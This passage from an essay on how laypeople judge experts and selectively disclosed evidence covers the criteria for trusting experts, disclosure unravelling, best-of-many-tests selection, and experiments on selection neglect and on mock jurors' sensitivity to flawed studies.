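4. She doesn't, so her verdict on the experts deserves no more confidence than the verdict of an expert who wanders into someone else's subject.

Philosophers use the term epistemic trespassing for experts making judgments outside their field. A common example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted, against the medical evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Levy reasons that if Pauling's expertise in chemistry did not make him reliable on medicine, someone with no expertise will do no better.

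The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which he defends criterion by criterion. Industry spokesmen who have rehearsed their answers will out-argue real experts who haven't. The number of experts who agree matters only if they are independent enough, and it takes an insider to know how much reliance on colleagues is normal. Scientists have to take most of their colleagues' work on trust, so a novice who thinks that each should check everything personally may mistake ordinary science for groupthink. A novice who turns to meta-experts has to decide which of them to believe. Dissenters often have excellent credentials too. Frederick Seitz, who supported campaigns that cast doubt on established science, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Climate sceptics point out that climate scientists also have a financial interest, because they depend on grants, and a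 novice can't easily work out why that should matter less than oil money.

Levy concludes that people can use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people universities promote, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust the guests it introduces as experts. Both are behaving sensibly, given the sources they already trust. If one ends up badly misinformed, it is because she started from unreliable sources, and checking more credentials won't help her.

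The third premise is strongest for disputes that skilled opponents prolong, which are the ones Levy mostly discusses, but it is less convincing as a claim about every criterion. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, points to Finnur Dellsén's argument that novices can use open disagreement as one sign that experts think independently. Novices can notice that cosmologists argue about whether the universe is curved, even if they don't understand the dispute. Since the cosmologists evidently don't just copy one another, novices have a reason to believe them when they agree about the universe's age.

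### Track records that anyone can check

Goldman (2001) gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can tell now whether it is right, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see for themselves. If the same people repeatedly get such predictions right, novices who know no astronomy can infer that those people have special knowledge. The same applies to repairs that start dead engines. Luck is an unlikely explanation because there are so many ways to be wrong about the date of an eclipse or the cause of a breakdown.

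Experts with proven track records train others and can vouch for them, so Goldman thinks a few checked records can support a novice's trust in many people she could never check herself.

Levy replies that when success is that easy to see, people have usually settled the dispute already. That may be true, but it concedes that some of the trust novices now extend began with successes that they, or people like them, could see for themselves. But such records cover few of the questions still in dispute. Successful eclipse predictions are a good reason to trust astronomers on eclipses, but less reason to trust an astronomer's opinion on how much to spend on telescopes.

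Track records can also mislead a novice because some good ones are due to luck. If 1,000 pundits each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 55 would get at least eight right, and those 55 would be the ones to advertise their records. Weather forecasters are easier to judge because they make public forecasts every day. A novice could note each day a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, and check after a year whether it rained on about 70 per cent of those days.

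Specialists sometimes disagree even about the outcome. Levy mentions the recession that began in 2008. One estimate attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries to it, while other research finds that total deaths tend to fall in recessions. If specialists can't agree about how many people died, a novice can't use the outcome to judge their forecasts.

### When the experts disagree

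Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public should not try to settle disputes between experts. He is answering three philosophers who hold that nobody has expert authority on matters of public interest unless the public trusts them. Their test case is covid vaccination for children aged 12 to 15. The American health agency, the CDC, recommended it. Britain's vaccination committee advised against it because of uncertainty about safety, but the British government approved it anyway.

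Watson separates two disagreements in this story. The first, between the committee and the CDC, was about medical facts. He thinks the public should have suspended judgement until the specialists had settled them, and that asking non-experts to break the tie would make no sense. The second was between the committee and the government, which were answering different questions because the government also counted the harm that isolation rules did to children's schooling and mental health. In the terms used for the plastic bags, they had drawn different boundaries. Laypeople can have a reasonable opinion about whether schooling should count, provided someone tells them what each side included.

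He also thinks the public can do harm by overruling specialists. In 1995 Shell planned to sink a disused oil platform, the Brent Spar, but dismantled it on land after protests by environmental groups. Watson quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who writes that all parties later accepted that sinking it would have been better for the environment.

In the essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes coming to a similar view through his own reading. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for the state of animals that stop trying to escape something unpleasant after finding that nothing works. Alexander was convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer who rearranged the chronology of the ancient world, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. Other eccentric historians also persuaded him, although their theories contradicted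 each other. He decided to stop weighing arguments about ancient history and accept whatever the professors believe. He limits this policy to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

The reasoning has the same form as Goldman's point about copied opinions. If a clever advocate can make a false case sound convincing to a novice as often as a true one, her conviction is no evidence that the case is true, and she should keep her earlier belief. This policy doesn't improve her discernment, because she ignores good arguments as well as bad ones. A reader who followed it would have ignored Hann's unsound claim that 31 reuses are enough for a cotton bag, but also his fair point that ozone damage deserves less weight. The policy also gives little protection against the battery advertisement, which presents a number without an argument.

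### Admitting what one doesn't know

Skipper adds a test that is easy to apply: people worth trusting admit to what they don't know. He states it as an inequality about probabilities:

P(*p* | T*p* & H*q*) > P(*p* | T*p*)

A listener should be more confident in an adviser's claim if she has also heard the adviser admit not knowing whether some other claim is true. For example, one doctor might say that cannabis relieves depression while another says that it doesn't. If only the first has admitted to not knowing whether music helps with epilepsy, that is a small reason to believe the first doctor about cannabis.

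Suppose half of all advisers are careful and half are careless. Careful advisers assert 90 per cent of the true claims they are asked about and 10 per cent of the false ones, while careless advisers assert 60 and 40 per cent. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, a listener who hears an unknown adviser assert it should be 75 per cent confident in it. Suppose also that careful advisers admit ignorance on some other question 60 per cent of the time and careless ones 20 per cent. If the listener hears such an admission, the probability that the adviser is careful rises to 75 per cent, and her confidence in the claim should rise to 82.5 per cent.

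Skipper proves that the inequality holds whenever three conditions are met. The admission must make it less likely that the adviser would assert *p* if *p* were false, must not count against *p* itself, and must not make the adviser less likely to assert *p*. He thinks these conditions usually hold, but not always. Someone who names the capital of France and then admits to not knowing the capital of Italy sounds confused or insincere, and the admission should not raise anyone's confidence in the first answer. The rule also covers only flat assertions. "I suspect it works, but I might be wrong" gives a listener less reason to believe the claim than "it works".

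Watson is sceptical of all such signs, including humility, honesty, openness and older ones such as credentials, because impostors can copy them. For example, a speaker who has read Skipper can admit to a harmless gap in her knowledge before making her pitch.

### Real experts who select their facts

The tests philosophers list are best at exposing people who lack expertise. An expert who frames information selectively has that expertise, so they pass most of the tests honestly.

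Credentials are almost no help in detecting misleading framing. The physicists at the National Ignition Facility, the Danish researchers who compared shopping bags and the Google researchers who measured a prompt would all place high in Anderson's ranking. Their training is a good reason to believe their measurements, but not to trust the choice of which measurements reach the public or how headlines describe them.

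Agreement among experts can make a novice more likely to be misled. A novice who asked other physicists whether the 2022 fusion shot had a target gain of about 1.5 would have found that they independently agreed it did. By Goldman's arithmetic, she should then be almost certain of the claim, which is true. But their agreement would not have told her whether the figure was relevant to power stations, which is what she needed to know. Checking a claim against the consensus in the wider field can mislead in the same way. Someone who checked Komen's advertisement against medical opinion would have learned that mammograms prevent some deaths, and might have taken that as support for the advertisement's comparison of survival rates.

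A conflict of interest at least gives a novice a reason to look harder. But fair advocates have interests too, and researchers with no apparent stake can also mislead. Interests can also distort research through choices that are each innocent on their own. Levy notes that tobacco companies paid for research into causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Those causes are real, though very rare, and a novice who checked the findings would have found nothing wrong with them. He thinks it takes expertise to see why that money corrupted research in a way that government grants do not.

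Arguments help a novice judge an expert only if someone disputes them. Nobody disputes the battery advertisement, so a novice can't see whether objections go unanswered. Anderson's rule against picking out favourable data also tends to depend on a rival expert to accuse someone of breaking it, and the novice then has to decide which of the two to believe.

Track records are better evidence for claims that a novice can't assess at first but can check later. The battery buyer will discover on her first long drive how little range a ten-minute stop adds, and she or her friends can hold that against the company next time. But nobody will ever see the ozone damage from her cotton bag or find out whether a mammogram saved her life. A woman whose screening finds a harmless tumour may even count her survival as proof that the advertisement was right.

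Skipper's test can fail here. His central condition is that people who admit ignorance are less likely to assert falsehoods, but a selective advocate misleads without asserting any. A reader applying the test would have trusted Google's researchers more because they listed exclusions, even though the list was incomplete.

Avitabile and Demichelis propose judging experts by whether they help or hinder public discussion of the question. This standard addresses misleading framing more directly, since an expert who publishes the method and the unflattering figures lets others audit the work. The Danish bag study does well by this standard, but publishing those details could not help people who saw only the headline number. Novices also cannot always tell when someone is hindering discussion, since the students selling land mistook a true but misleading reply for an answer.

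Watson ends his article by suggesting that novices should build relationships with experts in neighbouring fields and use them to calibrate their trust, much as the members of a hospital team rely on one another without inspecting each other's certificates. A novice without such a contact may have to suspend judgement. A neighbour who designs phone batteries has no stake in the car and knows that charging slows as a battery fills. The novice can ask him what he would want to know before a long drive, rather than whether the advertisement is true, so he can supply the missing comparison that none of the other tests provides. This depends on her having the right neighbour and thinking to ask him about a claim she had no obvious reason to doubt.

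## What an audience can infer from what an advocate leaves out

A buyer can learn something from what a battery maker leaves out, because she knows that the maker chose what to publish. Economists have shown that under strict conditions she can deduce everything the maker knows, including what it would rather hide. Technical claims rarely meet those conditions, and in laboratory games many people infer less than they could even when the conditions hold.

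### Reading silence

Suppose a laboratory grades batteries for cold-weather charging from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each grade is equally common. A maker can publish its grade or withhold it, but can't publish a false one. Buyers pay more for a battery they expect to be better.

If every maker kept its battery's grade quiet, buyers would expect the average, a 3. A maker with a 4 or a 5 would then earn more by publishing its grade. Once those makers have published, the unpublished grades are all 1s, 2s and 3s, so buyers should expect a 2, and makers with a 3 would also earn more by publishing.

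| Grades still silent | What buyers should expect from silence | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Economists call it unravelling when makers of better products disclose their grades until only the worst keep quiet, so a buyer who sees no grade can correctly assume the lowest. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, trace the argument to several papers, including ones that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. If unravelling happened everywhere, the law would need to ban false statements but not require disclosure. In practice, the 2015 paper notes, many restaurants posted their hygiene grades only when the law made them, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

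The argument works only if makers cannot fake a grade and can publish one at almost no cost. Buyers must agree on which grades are better, notice when a grade is missing, and follow every step of the reasoning. Above all, they must know that the maker has a grade it could have published.

In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye worked out what happens when buyers can't be sure that a silent maker has a grade to publish. Suppose there are 100 makers. Twenty never had their batteries graded and can't prove it, and the other 80 are spread evenly over the five grades. If the 1s and 2s keep quiet, buyers face 52 silent makers, made up of 20 untested ones, whose batteries average a 3, and 32 with a 1 or a 2. The average battery in that group is about a 2.1, so a maker with a 2 does slightly better by staying silent than by publishing, and unravelling stops there. If half of all makers were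 untested, the average would be about 2.6.

Buyers in this example reason perfectly and their estimates are right on average, but they still overrate every grade-1 battery by about one grade and underrate the typical untested battery by nearly as much.

The woman reading "charges in ten minutes" is worse off than Dye's buyers, who know that a grade from 1 to 5 might be missing. The advertisement gives her a number, so she may not notice that anything has been left out. If the small print said that the ten minutes covered charging from 10 to 50 per cent, a reader who knew that car makers usually quote 10 to 80 per cent would rightly take the odd range as a bad sign, but a newcomer would see nothing unusual. Similarly, only readers who knew that screening trials count deaths could have seen the missing death rates as a reason to doubt Komen's advertisement.

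### The best of an unknown number of figures

Advocates usually publish something, often the best figure they have. Suppose a maker compares its battery with a rival's on *m* tests. The two batteries are equally good, but each test has random error, so the measured differences scatter independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The maker publishes only the test on which its battery came out furthest ahead.

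| Tests run (*m*) | Average lead on the best test | Chance that the best lead exceeds 1.64 | Reader's confidence after a published lead of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 23% | 71% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% | 54% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 64% | 21% |

A maker whose battery is no better than its rival's can expect to report a lead of 1.9 standard deviations if it runs 20 tests and publishes only the best result. A single test would produce a lead at least that large only about 3 per cent of the time.

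The last column is for a reader who starts out thinking it equally likely that the battery is no better than its rival or that it is better by one standard deviation on every test. After a published lead of 2.0, the odds that it is better are

4.48 × 0.861^(*m* − 1)

The first number is how strong the evidence would be if the result came from the only test. The second reduces that strength for each unpublished test, all of which must have come out below 2.0. An equal battery scores below 2.0 in 98 per cent of tests, but a better one does so in only 84 per cent. By *m* = 20 the reduction is so large that the published lead counts against the battery, because a better battery's best lead in 20 tests would typically be about 2.9.

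A reader needs to know *m* to make this correction. Without it, they can't tell whether 82 or 21 per cent is right, because the published figure is the same in both cases. Preregistration helps because researchers register their planned measures before they collect data, so outsiders can see how many there were.

Real tests overlap, which weakens the effect. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 leads by about 1.3 standard deviations on average instead of 1.9. Flattering figures can also come from real differences rather than chance. The gap between the climate and ozone figures for cotton bags came from a real difference between two kinds of harm, so an advocate could get a flattering figure by choosing which harm to report.

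*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023), an economics paper, models an advocate as a sender who can prove each result he shows but can't prove that he has shown them all. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) cites a result by Gao (2025) in which the sender shows only the most favourable signal. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by behaving differently, and no other equilibrium is better for the audience. Showing only the best figure may therefore be ordinary behaviour for an advocate when everyone expects it.

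In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a nearly optimal strategy for an advocate with plenty of data is to claim that things are somewhat better than they are, then publish a large set of results chosen to look the way a full set would if the claim were true. That set could include some mediocre results, so their presence doesn't prove that the advocate has been candid. The analysis also suggests that when data are cheap, advocates may collect more than they need to have more to choose from.

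### Asking why the speaker chose this fact

Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates the same problem with a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He must tell the truth but can choose which facts to mention. For example, he points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. If the listener simply adds up such facts, an arguer with enough of them to choose from can make her believe anything.

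Yudkowsky says the listener should ask how likely this speaker would have been to say the same thing if the box were empty, and how likely if it held the diamond. He illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, each with equal probability. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky writes that the chance that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything".

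Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time, and a speaker who has seen ten flips names three that landed heads. The chance that the coin favours heads depends on how he chose which flips to report, even though the listener hears the same report. If he picked those three flips before looking, each head doubles the odds and the chance is 89 per cent. If he always reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6 per cent. If he names three heads whenever there are at least three, the chance is 59 per cent, because he could do so nearly always with a coin that favours heads and about 70 per cent of the time with the other.

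Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows the best evidence for her own side has no reason to imagine that more of it is hidden, and a true fact against her side is still evidence. He thinks people should be most wary when they hear about a subject for the first time and from one side only. Courts deal with this by hearing two sides, so somebody has a motive to bring up each fact. The battery buyer is hearing one side for the first time, and she doesn't know how the maker chooses which figures to publish.

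### Guessing what a silent sender holds

Jin and colleagues tested the unravelling argument in a game with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, who played 45 rounds in pairs. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5 and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, and both players knew this. All the conditions for unravelling held, so receivers should have guessed 1 whenever the sender was silent.

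Across all sessions, senders reported more than 90 per cent of the 4s and 5s and just over 80 per cent of the 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of the 2s and 11 per cent of the 1s. Most players got no feedback between rounds. In their sessions, the secret number averaged about 1.7 to 1.8 when senders stayed silent, while receivers guessed between 2.2 and 2.3. These guesses were high enough to make hiding a 2 profitable. Senders seemed to understand this, because their estimates of what receivers would guess were about right on average. In some sessions people switched roles at random, and the same players who exploited silence as senders guessed too high after a silence as receivers.

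In one group of 90 people, the researchers revealed the secret number after every round. By the last 15 rounds, receivers in this group guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46. Receivers without feedback were still guessing about 2.1 to 2.2 when the true average was 1.6 to 1.7. Players who saw a summary of how often senders had reported each number guessed no better afterwards, and neither did those who played once more for ten times the money.

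Jin and colleagues conclude that buyers may learn to infer something from a seller's silence about qualities they notice at once, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, but not about the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. Most of the misleading figures in the earlier cases also concern things an audience would not notice at once.

### Forgetting the evidence that isn't there

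In Jin's game a sender either gave the whole answer or said nothing, but advocates more often give part of it. Selection neglect is the mistake of treating that part as a fair sample of the whole. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested for this mistake in an experiment where participants knew exactly how the evidence was chosen.

Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

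In one task, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. Someone who saw 150 first and guessed "above" would then see 110, 150 and 110. She could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100, with an expected average of 70, and so estimate 110. Someone who overlooked the missing numbers and averaged the four she saw would answer 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number.

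Enke scored neglect from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for ignoring the missing numbers. The average was about 0.5, but few people scored near it. Just over half of the participants answered consistently enough to show a stable pattern, and 87 per cent of those either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. Feedback on six practice tasks did not reduce neglect. This may not contradict Jin's result, since Enke's participants had far less practice. Chance could also hide their mistake, because the true average often differed from even the best possible estimate.

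Several results suggest that people forgot the missing numbers rather than failing to work them out. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100 or all below it, almost 80 per cent answered correctly. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so participants only had to remember that each missing number was worth 100 on average. They ignored the missing numbers just as often.

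Participants were more likely to forget the missing numbers when the arithmetic was harder. In a simple version of the experiment, every number was 70 or 130. In a complex version, the low numbers were still all 70, but the high ones took six values from 104 to 150. For participants who had guessed "above", a missing number was a 70 in both versions, so the correction was equally easy. But median neglect was zero in the simple version and about 0.3 higher in the complex one. Enke's explanation is that people busy calculating with the visible numbers have less attention left for the missing ones. A press release full of unfamiliar units might have the same effect on a lay reader, though the experiment did not test that.

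Enke then added one line to the instructions and the screen, reminding participants to pay attention to the numbers that the computer did not show them. The line contained no new information, but median neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3. Some participants still made the mistake, which suggests that they also found the logic of selection difficult.

Economists who model persuasion sometimes assume that audiences average what they see without accounting for what was left out. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) uses that assumption but notes that recent evidence suggests audiences are somewhat sceptical, though not sceptical enough.

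### When people know the rule, and when they only know there is one

Selection neglect disappeared on average in one version of an experiment reported in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022). The experiment gave 186 students in Valencia a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, which was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten periods, the computer drew five balls and showed the student every red one, but each blue one had only a 10 per cent chance of being shown. The student then guessed how many of the 100 balls were red, for a possible prize of €10.

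A third of the students knew the exact rule the computer used to hide draws. They chose 60, the highest answer, 31.3 per cent of the time, close to the one-third that would be right on average. Another third knew only that the computer would hide some draws, and they chose 60 in 53.1 per cent of their guesses. The rest didn't know that it would hide any, and they chose 60 in 56.6 per cent of theirs. The last two groups did not differ significantly, so the warning alone made little or no difference.

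Many students in those two groups saw almost nothing but red balls, period after period, although they knew that at most 60 per cent of the balls were red. This should have made them suspicious, but they grew more confident as the experiment went on and were as confident as the students who knew the rule. Students who had studied statistics did no better, and the more reflective students followed the mistaken method more consistently.

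Enke's participants also knew the exact rule, and many of them ignored it. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that complexity explains the difference. Their students could count the hidden blue balls by subtracting the red ones from five, whereas Enke's participants had to estimate the missing numbers and include them in an average. Among students who knew the rule, the bias vanished on average, but only 57 per cent of guesses were the best available.

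These results are consistent with each other if a reader needs both to remember that something is missing and to have some idea what it is. Enke's reminder worked because participants already knew enough to work out what was missing. The warned students in Valencia couldn't work it out, and they went on as though nothing were missing.

### Other people's successes and mutual funds

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, studied selective evidence that nobody designs to mislead. Participants decided whether to invest €1 in projects that each paid €3.40 if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Before deciding, a participant saw one of the dice and a record of how earlier projects had turned out. The record covered only projects in which other people had invested, usually because they had seen a high number on a different die.

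A project whose visible die shows a 7 succeeds 21 per cent of the time, too rarely to be worth €1. If the earlier investors chose only projects on which their own die showed at least 6, about 40 per cent of the recorded projects with a 7 succeeded, which makes a 7 look like a good bet. Participants knew how the dice worked and could have ignored the record. Someone indifferent to risk should have invested only on a 9 or a 10, which is 20 per cent of the time.

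In a laboratory experiment with 192 participants, people who saw the complete record invested 28 per cent of the time in the last five rounds, and those who saw the selected record invested 36 per cent. The figure rose to 42 per cent when the researchers replaced one of the earlier investors with a computer that could see all three dice and backed only winners. Better-informed selection produces a more misleading record, so an advocate who knows a field well should mislead a naive audience more than an advocate who knows it less well.

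To separate mistaken beliefs from a taste for gambling, Barron and colleagues ran an online version in which participants also chose among lotteries with stated odds. One set used the true odds of the dice game and the other used the odds that the selected record suggested. Of 202 people in the main version, 3 per cent invested in the dice game exactly as they did in the lotteries with the true odds, and about 80 per cent were at least partly misled by the record. Using two dice instead of three reduced the mistake but left most of it. Neither leading questions about the problem nor a table of how many projects earlier investors had taken on made a difference. This differs from Enke's result with the reminder, probably because participants who noticed the problem here still faced a difficult calculation.

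*Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) is the closest of these studies to real advocacy. Mutual funds pool many people's money to buy shares and bonds. One company may run dozens of them, so the performance of its best fund is a best-of-*m* figure. Koehler and Mercer found that the median advertised fund ranked somewhere between the 79th and 100th percentiles for performance. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to the advertised results as if they were typical, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In a further experiment, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the mistake for a large, well-known company.

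Koehler and Mercer conclude that people generally ignore the set a figure was chosen from, but understand selection once they notice it. A reader who learns that a company advertising two successful funds runs 28 others can see, without knowing finance, that the two may have been picked for their results. She also learns roughly how many results the company had to choose from, a number that makers of batteries and chatbots seldom publish for their own tests.

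### From number games to technical claims

In one respect these experiments were easier than judging a technical claim. Participants usually knew how many numbers there were and what values they could take, and the missing numbers were of the same kind as those on the screen. Enke designed the task to be simple and expects correcting for missing information to be much harder in real life. A participant who remembers the missing numbers can fill in a 70 for each, but the battery buyer has no similar value to use, even if someone reminds her that the maker has left things out. She is most like the warned students in Valencia. A general reminder that advocates select their evidence would probably help her less than Enke's reminder helped his participants, unless it also named the missing figure.

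In other respects the games were harder than real life. The tasks were unfamiliar, and participants had little time and couldn't look anything up or ask a friend. Shoppers, by contrast, have years of practice at discounting advertisements. But the mutual fund study used a familiar kind of advertisement, and professionals still made the mistake. Jin and colleagues also cite research on film studios that refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. These films tend to be worse, and box-office figures suggest that audiences don't fully infer this.

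The games are a better guide to selective metrics than to boundary choices. A company that publishes one of its 20 tests has hidden the other 19, much as Enke's computer hid numbers. With the fusion results, the problem was what counted as "energy in". A lay reader could remember that some results were missing and still not think of the laser's electricity, because she would first have to question what the figure in front of her means.

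None of the number games measured discernment either. Participants never had to tell a speaker who selected evidence from one who didn't, so those who corrected for selection might have discounted a fair speaker's evidence just as heavily. Such discounting can be a mistake. In one version of the dice game, everyone saw the same die as the earlier investors. The record still left out every project that nobody had backed, but its success rates were accurate, so a participant who discounted them would have been wrong. Buyers who always assume the worst of a silent battery maker would also be wrong about Dye's 20 untested batteries, valuing them at grade 1 when their average grade is 3.

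## Experiments on spotting flawed studies and real expertise

Mock-trial experiments measure discernment by comparing the ratings of participants who read an expert's account of a sound study with the ratings of others who read the same account with a flaw added. General suspicion would lower the ratings of both versions. Related experiments test whether laypeople can predict which published findings will hold up when scientists repeat the research, and whether they can tell a real expert from someone who shares their opinions.

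### Flaws that mock jurors noticed and missed

In 2009 the psychologists Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 people a fictional sexual harassment case to judge. The plaintiff's expert described an experiment on how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) reports a similar test with 223 people eligible for jury service. In this case a girl accused her stepfather of abuse, and an expert for the defence described his research on how suggestive questions distort children's memories.

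Some participants read a sound version of the defence expert's study, in which a medical student gave 200 ten-year-olds a health check. An interviewer posing as a nurse then asked half of the children neutral questions about the check and the other half suggestive questions containing misleading information. She didn't know what result the researchers expected. If the second group made more mistakes, the suggestive questions were probably the cause. Other participants read a version with one of three flaws.

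One version had no control group to compare the result with. The interviewer asked every child suggestive questions, and the children might have made just as many mistakes with neutral ones.

Another contained a confound, a second difference between the groups that could also explain the result. The neutral questions were all about the main events, such as what the medical student did, while the suggestive ones were all about minor details, such as how the room looked. Children may have done worse on the suggestive questions only because they hadn't paid attention to the room.

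The last had experimenter bias because the interviewer knew the expected result and could have steered the children without meaning to, for instance through her tone of voice.

In both experiments, participants rated the expert's evidence significantly lower than the sound version when the control group was missing, but the confound and the experimenter bias made no reliable difference. McAuliff and Duckworth could have missed a small effect, but they had an 88 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Verdicts did not depend on which version people read in either experiment.

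Most participants remembered the flawed feature of the study they read. When McAuliff and Duckworth asked them afterwards to choose between two descriptions of the study, 93 per cent of those who read the version without a control group chose correctly, as did 86 per cent for the confound and 90 per cent for experimenter bias. Nearly everyone in the last group remembered that the interviewer knew what to expect, but they didn't count it against the study because they didn't know that it mattered.

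Lead time similarly confounded Komen's comparison of survival rates. A reader who had learned only to ask "compared with what?" would have seen that there was a comparison and accepted it.

People don't always notice a missing control group either. In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, the flaw affected only participants who enjoy demanding mental work. In another 2008 experiment, by Lora Levett and Kovera, it affected participants only after an opposing expert had criticised the study's method.

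Because the testimony stated each flaw, these experiments test whether people recognise a problem when they read about it. Real advocates can leave the problem out, and then the audience has to think to ask about it. The failures in these experiments are therefore a better guide to real testimony than the successes. Jurors who don't object to a confound that the testimony describes are unlikely to suspect one that nobody mentions, whereas jurors who do object to a missing control group might still not wonder about it if an expert said only that children made many mistakes under suggestive questioning.

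Other differences from a real trial could have made participants either better or worse than jurors at spotting the flaw. Participants could reread the testimony, which jurors in court can't do. But they couldn't discuss the case with anyone who might have pointed out the flaw.

### Judges and lawyers

In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that judges must keep unreliable science out of court. It expected cross-examination and opposing experts to limit the harm from any that got through. A 2001 national survey by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues suggested that few judges were prepared to screen scientific evidence. The Court had listed falsifiability, meaning that a theory can in principle be proved wrong, as a test of good science, but only 5 per cent of the state judges who responded clearly understood it.

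Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, asked judges whether they would admit an expert's study as evidence in a harassment case. Overall, 17 per cent said yes, and the quality of the research made no significant difference. The sound study would have been admitted by 17 per cent, the one without a control group by 11 per cent, the one with a confound by 17 per cent and the one with experimenter bias by 24 per cent. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal had no effect. The judges rejected the sound study about as often as the flawed ones, so their high rejection rate does not show that they spotted the flaws.

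Judges with scientific training did somewhat better. They rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than other judges did, but rated studies with the other two flaws no differently. The researchers didn't assign the training, so the trained judges may have differed from the others in other ways.

Lawyers were even more suspicious. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera describes a study in which 95 per cent of attorneys said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, whatever the quality of the research. That may only show that lawyers routinely oppose the other side's evidence. But they also rarely mentioned the design of the research in their plans for cross-examination, and when they did, they questioned the sound study as often as the flawed ones.

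### Rating a study and acting on it

Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, tested whether people respond to signs of quality in research summaries. They ran two experiments, each with one group of people with doctorates in any subject and one group of laypeople, with 89 to 91 people per group. Participants read short criminal cases in which research suggested that a witness's memory was unreliable, then rated their confidence in the research and the suspect's guilt on a 100-point scale.

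Each summary described a study with about 10 or about 1,000 participants. In the first experiment, some summaries also stated that the researchers had preregistered the study, and the rest didn't mention preregistration. All participants first read a glossary explaining such terms and had to pass a test on it before continuing.

| Average confidence in the research, first experiment | People with doctorates | Laypeople |
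|---|---|---|
| About 10 participants | 43 | 53 |
| About 1,000 participants | 70 | 68 |
| Preregistration not mentioned | 55 | 60 |
| Preregistered | 58 | 60 |

Sample size strongly affected both groups' ratings, though it affected laypeople's less than those of people with doctorates. The second experiment compared original studies, replications (which repeat an earlier study) and meta-analyses (which combine the results of many studies). People with doctorates gave these average ratings of 57, 62 and 64, while laypeople rated all three about the same.

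Preregistration is the only one of these signs that bears directly on selective metrics, but laypeople gave it no weight, even though they had just learned what it meant. This may have been reasonable, since Wiechert and colleagues cite evidence that preregistered psychology studies are not necessarily easier to replicate. Sample size is easy to understand but doesn't reveal a boundary choice. A battery maker that timed 1,000 cells in a warm room would get a precise figure that doesn't apply in winter.

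None of these signs had a clear effect on judgements of guilt. In three of the four groups, the ratings were 9 to 12 times more likely if sample size had no effect on guilt than if it had one. For the people with doctorates in the first experiment, the evidence was inconclusive. Average guilt ratings stayed between 45 and 50, and participants who trusted the research more were no more inclined to think the suspect innocent. The research seems to have hardly influenced their judgements of guilt, which would explain why its quality made no clear difference. That is understandable, because a general finding about memory is weak evidence of whether a particular suspect is guilty.

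Wiechert and colleagues warn against concluding that research quality is irrelevant to juries. Their participants had nothing at stake, didn't deliberate and heard no opposing arguments. The research always favoured the suspect, no other evidence competed with it, and a single rating may have missed small changes of mind. The contrast in study size, 10 people against 1,000, was also extreme, and participants saw both kinds of study in quick succession. In a real trial, jurors might see one study of 80 people and have nothing to compare it with.

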